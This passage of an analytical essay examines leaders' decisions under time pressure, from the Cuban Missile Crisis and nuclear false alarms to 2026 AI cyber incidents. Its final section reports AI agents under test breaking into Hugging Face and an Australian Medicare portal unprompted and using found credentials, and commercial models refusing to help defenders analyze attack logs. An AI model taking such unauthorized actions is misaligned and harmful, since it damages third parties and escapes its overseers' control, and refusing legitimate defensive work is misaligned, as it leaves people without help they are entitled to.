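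On the first day Kennedy leaned strongly toward bombing the missile sites, and much of the debate was about how many other targets to include. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, suggested a blockade that evening. Over the next few days the case for an immediate strike weakened. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and the diplomat George Ball objected that bombing without warning would resemble the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The president could also order an air strike after a blockade, but he could not undo a strike. On October 20 Kennedy chose a blockade, which he called a quarantine.

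Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. He had an interest in praising his brother's patience, but the records of the first day support his claim. The threat was no smaller on October 20 than on October 16, and the advisers were more tired, but by then they had found the weaknesses in their first idea. The case therefore supports the claim that a short decision window limits the search for options, and is evidence against the claim that danger alone must do so.

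It is less clear how much they widened their search. According to Esser, the psychologist Clark McCauley argued that the group made two decisions. It first agreed quickly that the missiles required a tough military response, and McCauley classed that decision as groupthink. It then considered carefully what form the response should take, which is the part Janis admired. On this reading, the extra days improved the choice among military measures but did little to make the group reconsider whether to use one.

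The six days of secrecy were also unusual, and partly luck, since a leak or an earlier Soviet announcement would have ended them. Dobbs writes in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that some scholars doubt the crisis offers policymakers much guidance today. A government that cannot expect a week of privacy may learn from it mainly how much that time helped.

### October 1962 and July 1914

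Holsti, Richard Brody and Robert North compared what the American and Soviet governments did in October 1962 with how each perceived the other's actions. Each side judged the other's moves fairly accurately. When one tried to ease the confrontation, the other usually recognized the attempt and responded in kind. In 1914, by contrast, the leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary tended to see more hostility than the other side's actions warranted.

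Kennedy and the leaders of 1914 also differed in how they saw their responsibility. Holsti, as quoted by George, found that European statesmen felt less and less responsible for their actions in 1914 as their options seemed to close. Wilhelm and Nicholas each waited for the other to stop. Kennedy instead worried about what Khrushchev could accept, and treated leaving him a way out as part of his own task.

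Both crises involved severe threats and short deadlines, so these conditions alone cannot have been enough to cause the failures of 1914. But the comparison cannot show what made the difference, because Kennedy also had nuclear weapons to fear, no mobilization timetable like Germany's, and only one main adversary. The first crisis also influenced the second. Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and told his brother that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about the missile crisis.

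Complexity scores suggest that the group was nevertheless under growing strain. In 1995, Karen Guttieri, Michael Wallace and Suedfeld analyzed documents from Kennedy's inner circle. Complexity rose as the group recognized how important the problem was and weighed solutions, then fell as no resolution appeared and options closed. Hawks and doves did not differ in complexity, in public or in private, so a preference for force was not a sign of simpler thinking.

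This seems to conflict with the 1977 study, in which complexity rose toward the climax of the same crisis, but the two studies used different material. Suedfeld and Tetlock scored diplomatic communications, while the 1995 study concentrated on the president's circle and included private discussions. It was also one of the two studies that found differences between public and private documents. A government's messages to its rival may become more complex while the thinking of its exhausted members becomes simpler.

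The Kennedy brothers did not show the decline. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, they were the only members of the group who knew of a secret understanding to withdraw American missiles from Turkey later in return for the removal of the missiles in Cuba. That would fit Janis and Mann's view that people keep thinking carefully while they believe a solution exists. But Bundy later named several other advisers who had been present when the president approved the offer on October 27. This makes the brothers' knowledge of the offer a weaker explanation for why they differed from the rest of the group, and their temperament or their authority over the outcome may have mattered as much.

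### Differences between individuals

Group averages can also hide members who stop functioning, like the two advisers who reportedly became passive during the missile crisis. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and adviser, wrote that he had seen how fatigue could "numb the good sense as well as the senses of normally articulate men". Robert Kennedy thought the pressure overwhelmed some people but brought out strengths that others had not known they had.

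Colleagues covered for the two advisers, and George observes that most people still rated the group's performance highly. The episode is evidence that acute stress can disable an experienced official and that a group can compensate. It would have been far more dangerous if the president had been one of the two, because nobody could have quietly taken over the president's duties.

The reported breakdowns of Stalin in 1941 and Eden in 1956 have attracted much attention. The account of Stalin's has changed as archives have opened. The register of visitors to his Kremlin office shows that he received officials for long hours in the first week after the German invasion. The gap comes only at the end of June, after the Soviet army's position in Belarus had collapsed, and he was back at work within days. Rabin's withdrawal in 1967, whatever its cause, was also brief. All three men had held up under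 earlier strain, so a good record did not guarantee that a leader would cope with the next crisis.

Research on the complexity of leaders' thinking has found similar variation, even in cases where nobody collapsed. Some leaders who spent a long time in high office, such as the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and the Duke of Wellington, kept thinking in fairly complex terms during crises that simplified the thinking of their colleagues and counterparts. They may have stayed in office so long because they coped well, or they may have learned to cope over their long careers. Paul Kowert found in 1996 that the complexity of American presidents' thinking fell less in a crisis if they were "open", meaning that they consulted more advisers and considered more options. Wide consultation may have protected their judgment, or presidents who are less easily shaken may find it easier to listen.

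## Do short decision windows favor the worst-case reading?

Kennedy's advisers had six days to find the weaknesses in their first idea. A captain who learns that an unknown aircraft is approaching his ship may have four minutes, and a president who hears that missiles are on their way may have ten or fifteen. A leader who acts on a worst-case reading of an ambiguous event in such a situation could kill many people by mistake. There are two reasons to expect a worst-case reading when time is short.

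Leaders with little time to decide may act on a false alarm for two reasons. Fear may make an attack seem more likely than the evidence warrants. A calm leader may also judge the odds correctly and still act on an unverified alarm, because the decision window will close before anyone can check it and ignoring a real attack would be worse than answering a false one. An outsider would see a government firing at something harmless in either case, but a calmer leader would have avoided only the first mistake.

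### An invented example

Suppose a radar station reports an aircraft flying toward a barracks where 900 soldiers are asleep. It may be a bomber, or an airliner with a broken radio and 300 people on board. The defense minister can have it shot down or hold fire. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the loss from not responding to a real attack (900 lives), and C the loss from responding to a false alarm (300 lives). For simplicity, assume the right choice causes no loss.

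If the minister holds fire, the expected loss is p × L. If she fires, it is (1 − p) × C. Firing is therefore the lesser risk when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

The threshold here is 300/1,200, or 0.25, so she should fire if the chance of an attack is above one in four, even if she thinks an attack is unlikely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, so that p is 0.5, the expected loss is 450 lives if she holds fire and 150 if she fires. Firing is therefore the better choice given what she knows, although it may well kill 300 innocent people.

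Now suppose she has time to ask air traffic control whether a scheduled flight has lost contact. An answer that points to an innocent explanation is ten times more likely if the alarm is false than if it is real. If she gets such an answer, the odds of a real attack fall from 1:1 to 1:10, so p falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and she holds fire. Her values and the first report are the same as before, so she decides differently only because she had time to check.

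The check is useful only if she can still stop a real bomber afterward. Suppose air traffic control gives a clean answer in 90% of false alarms and in 9% of real attacks. If she waits and fires only when the answer isn't clean, the expected loss is 55.5 lives, compared with 150 if she fires at once. This assumes that no soldiers die during the delay. If a real bomber would kill half the soldiers before she could stop it, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 260, and she should fire at once. With these numbers, she should wait only if the delay would let a real bomber kill less than about 23% of the soldiers.

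Stress can lead to the same order by changing a minister's estimate of p. Suppose a calm minister would put p at 0.2, which is below the threshold. Holding fire then has an expected loss of 180 lives, against 240 for firing. A frightened minister looking at the same screen puts p at 0.4. The expected loss is now 360 lives for holding fire and 180 for firing, so she fires. Fear has raised her estimate as much as new evidence that was 2.7 times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm would have.

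More time could help her too. A clean answer would lower her estimate from 0.4 to about 0.06 if she gave it full weight. But if cognitive rigidity makes her treat that answer as only 1.5 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real one, her estimate falls to 0.31 and she still fires. A longer decision window therefore corrects errors caused by haste more reliably than errors caused by fear.

### Anger and indifference

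Stress may also change how much a leader cares about being wrong. Post, Slovic and McDermott write in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that fear leads people to estimate risks as higher and choose more cautiously, while anger leads them to estimate risks as lower and choose less cautiously. An angry minister might also give little thought to the consequences of shooting down an airliner. If she treats C as 150 instead of 300, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.14, and she will fire at a p of 0.2 even if she hasn't overestimated the danger.

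Anger may be a more common reaction than fear. When Post and colleagues asked people to imagine a significant military escalation against the United States, 89% of the military respondents expected to feel high anger and only 29% expected to feel high fear. People are not always good at predicting their own feelings, and the scenario was a deliberate attack rather than a warning that might be false. But the result is a problem for any theory that treats stress in a crisis as mainly fear.

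Leaders can also undervalue other people's lives when calm and unhurried. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) describes "psychic numbing", in which each additional life at risk adds less to what people feel. It cites the analyst Daniel Ellsberg's account of American war plans, in which the expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The toll rose because planners assumed that hydrogen bombs would replace atomic bombs against much the same targets, not because anyone had decided that a war required so many more deaths. A leader who must use such a plan in a hurry may therefore start with a value of C that officials set too low years earlier.

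### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft, and the flight left 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it almost at once. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

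Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared what the crew said with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapons system.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An F-14 fighter, because of a military identification code | A civilian code, and no military code from the airliner |
| Height | Descending toward the ship | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet when the ship fired |
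| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |

The mistake began soon after takeoff, when an operator read a military identification code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the crew labeled the new contact an F-14. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, apparently because he was confused about time zones. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but most went out on a military channel that the airliner could not receive. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. Then crew members began to report that the aircraft was descending.

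According to the inquiry, Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. During that time the ship was turning hard at high speed and one of its guns had jammed. He had planned to engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles but held off until it was about 10 miles away.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had reprimanded the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship. The inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have played a major part in the incident. It described how the men who had accepted the F-14 label then unconsciously distorted the data to fit it, which it called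 "scenario fulfillment". Hurried people in Kruglanski and Freund's experiments similarly relied on whatever they had read first.

Under the formula, Rogers should have fired only if p exceeded about 0.45, assuming he weighed the lives of roughly 350 sailors against those of 290 passengers. If he expected no more deaths than on the Stark, the threshold would have been about 0.89. These figures are crude because a captain may reasonably give more weight to his own crew, and Rogers did not know how many passengers an airliner might be carrying. But someone who believes that an F-14 is diving toward his ship and ignoring every warning will probably put p above either threshold. This suggests that the main fault was in the information that reached Rogers, and that a calm captain who trusted the same reports might also have fired.

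It is less certain that stress caused the false reports. Later analysts pointed out that the system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. An operator who looked up the old number could therefore have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. The large displays also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the Navy had invested heavily in it and may have found stress a more convenient explanation than a confusing display.

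David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate Sides, was watching the same aircraft and decided that it was not a threat, partly because it was climbing. He later blamed Rogers's aggressiveness for the disaster. Carlson was not in the gun battle, so stress may explain why the two captains judged the aircraft differently, but they also differed in temperament and in the reports they received. The short decision window mattered either way, because with a few more minutes someone might have noticed that the aircraft was still climbing.

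### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its forces were expecting a counterattack. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

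Iranian investigators said the crew had moved its missile launcher and failed to realign the radar with north. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to be flying toward Tehran. The operator tried to report the contact to his command center, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh had an interest in making the time sound short. Still, a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 12 kilometers, about the range of the operator's own missiles, in 48 seconds. If the operator believed he was looking at a cruise missile, he had good reason to think he could not wait long for a reply.

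The operator may well have been frightened, but fear isn't needed to explain the accident. His instrument gave him false evidence, he could not reach anyone who could correct it, and he thought waiting would be dangerous. His position was close to that of the calm minister who has no time to check. Unlike her, though, he had superiors who had already weighed the risk of a mistake and told him to wait for approval. He broke that rule, so his conduct is harder to defend than hers, whatever his own estimate of p.

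Other officials had hours to prevent the disaster. They expected an attack on Tehran but left the airspace open to airliners, and several flights had taken off safely that morning. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign that Iran had planned to shoot down the aircraft, but blamed the authorities for the conditions that made the mistake possible. Most of the evidence about the missile crew comes from Iran, which had reason to blame the crew rather than more senior officials.

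### Four nuclear false alarms

A nuclear warning leaves little time, though more than these incidents did. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take 10 to 15. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning, reach the president and explain the options. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

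On November 9, 1979, screens at the main American command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. The air force sent up fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

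On June 3, 1980, displays again showed incoming missiles, first two and later more than 200. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip was putting twos in place of zeros. The missile counts changed erratically and differed from one command center to another, and the satellites and radars again detected nothing.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 came at a much tenser time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launch, but the missiles would not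 yet have been high enough for radar to detect. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that would have let him authorize a nuclear response. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

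Historians disagree about how close any of these alarms came to causing a war, and Chatham House (2022) notes much debate over which incidents count as near misses. The president did not have to make a decision in the American cases, and it is unclear how seriously Yeltsin took the 1995 alarm.

### Why nobody launched

| Incident | Time | Tension beforehand | Independent check | Cost of acting on a false alarm |
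|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Gun battle under way | Timetable and recorded height, which the crew misread | 290 lives |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About a minute or less | Counterattack expected | Command center, which the operator could not reach | 176 lives |
| American alarm, 1979 | About 6 minutes | Poor relations, but no direct crisis | Satellites and radars, which showed no launch | Probably nuclear war |
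| American alarm, 1980 | Minutes | Worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Satellites and radars, which showed no launch | Probably nuclear war |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Very high | None that could settle the matter in time | Probably nuclear war |
| Russian alarm, 1995 | Several minutes | Low | Continued tracking | Probably nuclear war |

Time alone does not distinguish the shootdowns from the false alarms. Rogers had nearly four minutes, and American officers cleared the 1979 alarm in about six. Those officers could contact stations that had their own sensors. The men on the Vincennes had several sources of information too, but most of it passed through the same few people, who had already decided that the aircraft was an F-14.

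Tension does not explain the difference between the cases either, because Petrov held back in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. He had no way to verify the warning in time, so he used the size of the reported attack as evidence. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, so a false alarm was more likely than a real attack to produce a report of five.

A mistake could also do far more harm in the nuclear cases, because launching on a false alarm could start the war that the missiles were supposed to prevent. In the formula, C is that harm and L is the extra loss from not answering a real attack immediately. A government with submarines at sea might lose some missiles by waiting, but it could still retaliate after a first strike. If C is 99 times as large as L, the threshold is 0.99, and a president who thinks there is a 50% chance that the attack is real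 should wait.

This restraint depends on what leaders believe about their own forces. If they expect a first strike to kill them and cut every link to their submarines, L may seem nearly as large as C, and the threshold falls toward 0.5. Holsti made a similar point about 1914, when leaders could safely wait but increasingly believed they could not. In 1983 many Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, so they might have seen Petrov's even odds as a reason to act.

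Petrov had to decide what to tell his superiors, not whether to launch. Weiner (2023), in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, argues that another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting five missiles. That seems too strong, because others would have had to believe the report and decide to retaliate, perhaps after the radars had failed to confirm it. But Petrov did spare them a decision they would have had to make within minutes.

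Weiner also objects to the common view that nuclear deterrence "fails safe" because cool heads and technical safeguards prevail. She thinks luck explains much of the record. Her argument is most convincing for 1983, when the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. In 1979 and 1980, officers used checks designed to catch false alarms, and another shift would probably have reached the same conclusion.

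The selection of cases makes the contrast look neater than it is. Writers study the two shootdowns because people died. Air defense crews correctly ignore harmless aircraft every day, but those decisions don't lead to inquiries. If a nuclear false alarm had led to a launch, few people might have survived to study it. The six cases can therefore suggest which conditions help people wait, but not how often they wait.

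### Fifteen minutes in a headset

No president has had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate against an apparent nuclear attack. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people might do. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname of the card that carries the president's authentication codes.

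*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a simulation in which the player, as president, hears an alarm and follows a military officer to a secure room with a clock counting down from 15 minutes. An officer warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. The president receives three attack options, and even the mildest is expected to cause between 5 million and 15 million casualties. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the deadliest would kill up to 45 million people. If the president hesitates, the officer presses for guidance.

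Weiner and Kütt conducted an experiment and two controlled observations, according to CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), an announcement of a talk by Weiner at Stanford. They collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to the Program on Science and Global Security, the Princeton research group that worked with them. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews.

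Most players launched. Kütt told a Guardian reporter in 2021 that most people so far had chosen an option that escalated the conflict and very few had decided not to respond, according to *'15 minutes to save the world'*, ISPR's reprint of the report. Riles gives a lower figure in a later interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, writing that two-thirds launched, often escalating the conflict, even when they had been warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. The two accounts may cover different groups of participants. Riles also says players had seven minutes to decide instead of 15, perhaps because the alarm, the move to the secure room and the briefing use up part of the countdown.

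The historical false alarms ended without a launch, but this does not contradict the simulation. Officers determined that the American alarms were false before a president had to decide whether to launch. The simulation begins after officers have failed to disprove a warning, and shows how someone with the power to launch might respond.

Why players launched is less clear. Weiner told The Guardian that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. This fits the account in which a calm person acts because there is no time to check. The countdown and the warning about losing the missiles make L seem large and the window short. But the alarm, the urgent voices and the thought of millions of deaths may also have frightened players, and everyone faced the deadline and the danger together. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask players how likely they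 thought a real attack was and compare people given different amounts of time.

In a lecture reported by the Program on Science and Global Security (2025), Weiner argued from her research that emotion and intuition dominate such decisions, and that decision-makers may form their preferences on the spot. The choice to launch is weak evidence for this by itself, because a player who believed the officer's warning and thought the missiles mattered could have reached the same choice by calculation. The interviews are better evidence, because they may show whether players considered a false alarm possible.

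A president might also behave differently from the players. The players knew that nobody would die, and some may have launched because that seemed to be the point of the game. A real president might have had briefings beforehand and would know the adversary and the events that led to the warning. The simulation also had a political purpose. Global Zero, a campaign against nuclear weapons, helped to fund it, and the group's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* describes how it presented the simulation to officials in 2020. The designers had reason to make the pressure vivid, though the pressure in a real crisis could easily be worse.

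### The options on the page

The simulation offered players three ways to attack. A president can always refuse to launch, but someone who sees only a list of strikes may choose among them without asking whether to strike at all. That leader would never compare p with the threshold in the formula.

Weiner tested this in a survey experiment separate from the simulation. More people decided not to launch when the list explicitly included that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Most of the difference came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner concluded that they had preferred not to launch but lacked the presence of mind to ask for an option they weren't offered. The psychologist Paul Slovic worked with Weiner and Kütt on a manuscript about how such lists affect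 nuclear decisions. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente similarly write that without an explicit "no launch" option, most people choose some form of retaliation, even when they are deeply uneasy about it.

Forgetfulness is one possible explanation. Seeing "do not launch" on an official list may also reassure people that advisers consider it respectable, and participants who did not see it may have thought the rules required them to pick a strike. Either way, the result makes the number of launches in the simulation harder to interpret, because some players might have held back if the list had included that option.

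Adding a strike to the list of options can also change people's choices. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the war, with American troop losses ranging from an unspecified number to 40,000, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and another that it would kill two million. Everyone then chose again from a list that included both strikes.

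Supporters of the smaller strike could now compare it with something far worse. Post and colleagues report that 37.4% of respondents changed their preference when the smaller strike was added. Some of them had already accepted the larger strike and were choosing to kill fewer people, so the figure does not measure how many abandoned restraint. But some people who had at first rejected nuclear weapons switched to the smaller strike, according to Scientific American.

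These respondents were answering an online survey about a war, not an alarm, and were in no danger themselves, so the effect of the list does not depend on fear or a countdown. A short decision window could still make the list matter more, because a president with only a few minutes has little chance to question it or ask for another.

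## How much time do fast-moving AI incidents leave leaders?

A missile warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide because the missile will soon land. There is no such deadline when an intruder is in a computer network, even if the intruder is an AI system that can work through thousands of steps in a weekend. Still, many people worry that AI incidents will move so fast that leaders will have less time to decide.

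Four things bear on that worry: how fast an incident unfolds, when someone notices it, when investigators establish its source (attribution), and when leaders must decide. The timing of each can differ widely. Software can finish an intrusion in three hours, and nobody may notice it for two months. A government may then have weeks to respond, or it may have to act the same day without knowing who was responsible.

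### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

Even before AI, it took time to identify who was behind an intrusion. In a case investigators called Solar Sunrise, intruders began breaking into unclassified American military computers on February 1, 1998, and by February 25 the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

The United States was then preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, which had closed several sites to weapons inspectors. By February 6 it was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators found that the intruders had used Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, warned President Clinton at an early stage that a cyber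 war might have begun and that Iraq might be behind it.

The computers held no classified records, but they held logistics and administrative data that the armed forces needed to deploy. An FBI memo of February 18, *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), noted that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns. The Independent's *Hacker breaks into Pentagon computer* listed Saddam Hussein, Hamas, North Korea, the Cali drug cartel and mischievous teenagers as suspects.

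After about three weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California. An older Israeli teenager had guided them.

According to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, an account from the military news service DVIDS, Hamre later said that after about the first week officials were convinced that hackers were probably responsible, although an overseas element left them unsure. If he remembered correctly, officials moved away from a worst-case interpretation within days, while the intrusions continued and troops were on the move. That would count against the claim that leaders under threat cling to their first belief. But Hamre said this after the FBI had found the boys, when it was easy to recall having suspected someone like them.

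The investigation was slow partly because the intruders hid their location by going through other computers, including some at universities. Investigators also needed legal permission to trace them. Harvard gave the FBI its system records on February 13, but on February 24 agents were still seeking the users' consent to copy Harvard's computers in full.

The pressure on officials came from the military timetable, and nothing in the case moved at machine speed. If the strikes had begun in the second week of February, Clinton might have had to decide, with only his officials' guess to go on, whether Iraq was already attacking American networks.

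### The incidents of 2026

The table gives the equivalent dates for incidents in 2026. The last row is an outage that some people suspected was an attack. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Took place | Noticed | Source known | Made public | Suspect in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | – | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12, by OpenAI | By August 12, by OpenAI | September 23 | None, because nobody outside OpenAI knew |
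| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | About July 11 | July 20 | July 16, with the source on July 21 | An AI agent of unknown origin |
| CIA and other US spy agencies | Several weeks before disclosure | – | Not known by late November | November 24 | China, unconfirmed |
| Outage at the US National Security Agency | November 17 | At once | Officials blamed patching the same day | November 17 | A hostile state or criminals, which officials denied |

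More cases may come to light. In late September, The New York Times reported that in at least four further incidents OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being told to, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026).

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder on the weekend of July 11 and ended the attack two days later, without knowing who was behind it. Less than 13 hours after first gaining access, the intruder controlled several of the company's computer clusters. On July 16 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

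Nobody seems to have publicly blamed a particular state or criminal group. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told The Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and ignored anything a human attacker could sell. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published before the source of the breach was public, mentioned state hackers and criminals only as groups starting to build similar tools.

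OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk the company gave. On July 16, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, it identified an attack on its own systems by agents it was testing. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on July 21, in a statement that credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention this exchange.

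Attribution took about nine days from detection, less than half as long as in 1998. Much of the improvement was luck, because the source was a company that was looking for the problem and called the victim for help, whereas a hostile government would have kept quiet.

AI also slowed the investigation in one respect. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the logs contained attack commands. Its staff switched to a Chinese model they could run on their own computers.

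### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, but officials found no evidence that it had accessed personal information. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, during a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face case, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

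Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10 it emailed the public tips mailbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone there saw the message. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, took the site offline that evening and rated the impact as low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the incident on September 19.

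The agent had finished its work about twelve weeks before the government heard about it. Few of those weeks were spent on technical investigation. The email identified both the breach and its source, so Australian officials never had to wonder whether a foreign state was responsible.

Albanese made the breach public on September 23 and announced a taskforce to review it urgently. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and said that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The attack was already over when Albanese heard about it. Part of the delay was within his own government, which took nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to his office.

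Officials did feel hurried by the prospect of publicity. On September 18 an aide to the responsible minister noticed that OpenAI was announcing other incidents within six or twelve business days, and wondered whether this one would be among them. The agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent. The next day another member of the minister's staff suggested bringing in Australia's AI Safety Institute, because "we will get asked when they were advised".

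### A suspected state

On November 24, The New York Times reported that intruders had breached a system that the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies used to analyze publicly available information. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed who was responsible, according to The Straits Times' reprint, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The breach reportedly took place several weeks earlier. According to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, CNN reported early signs that the breach came from China, but it was unclear whether the Chinese government was involved.

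Outlook India's *CIA Hacked* reports that suspicion arose partly because the intruder seemed to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released publicly in July. This is weak evidence, since anyone can download the tool, and the FBI had warned on November 13 that several groups were misusing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start by thinking there is a one-in-three chance that the Chinese government is responsible, and that its hackers are twice as likely as the other suspects to use Artex. Finding Artex would raise the chance to one in two. If the other suspects were just as likely to use it, finding it should not change the estimate. A leader who assumes that a Chinese tool means a Chinese attack has not considered how likely the other suspects are to use it, and a hurried leader is probably more likely to make this mistake.

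Attacks can move much faster than investigations. The FBI warned that in some attacks with Artex, intruders went from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026). Weeks after the breach at the spy agencies, investigators were still at a very early stage.

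Speed may sometimes make attribution easier. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that, according to Google's security researchers, automated attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. These traces should help defenders notice and reconstruct an attack, but they are less useful for finding out whether a government ordered it, which a leader would need to know before retaliating.

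### Outages that looked like an attack

The week before the spy agency breach became public, American officials had to explain a run of failures that looked like a coordinated attack. Within days, disruptions hit air traffic control, Microsoft's email service and several large banks, and on November 17 a network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use for classified messages went down. The United States was in conflict with Iran at the time. Members of Congress pressed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on whether so many failures could be a coincidence, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

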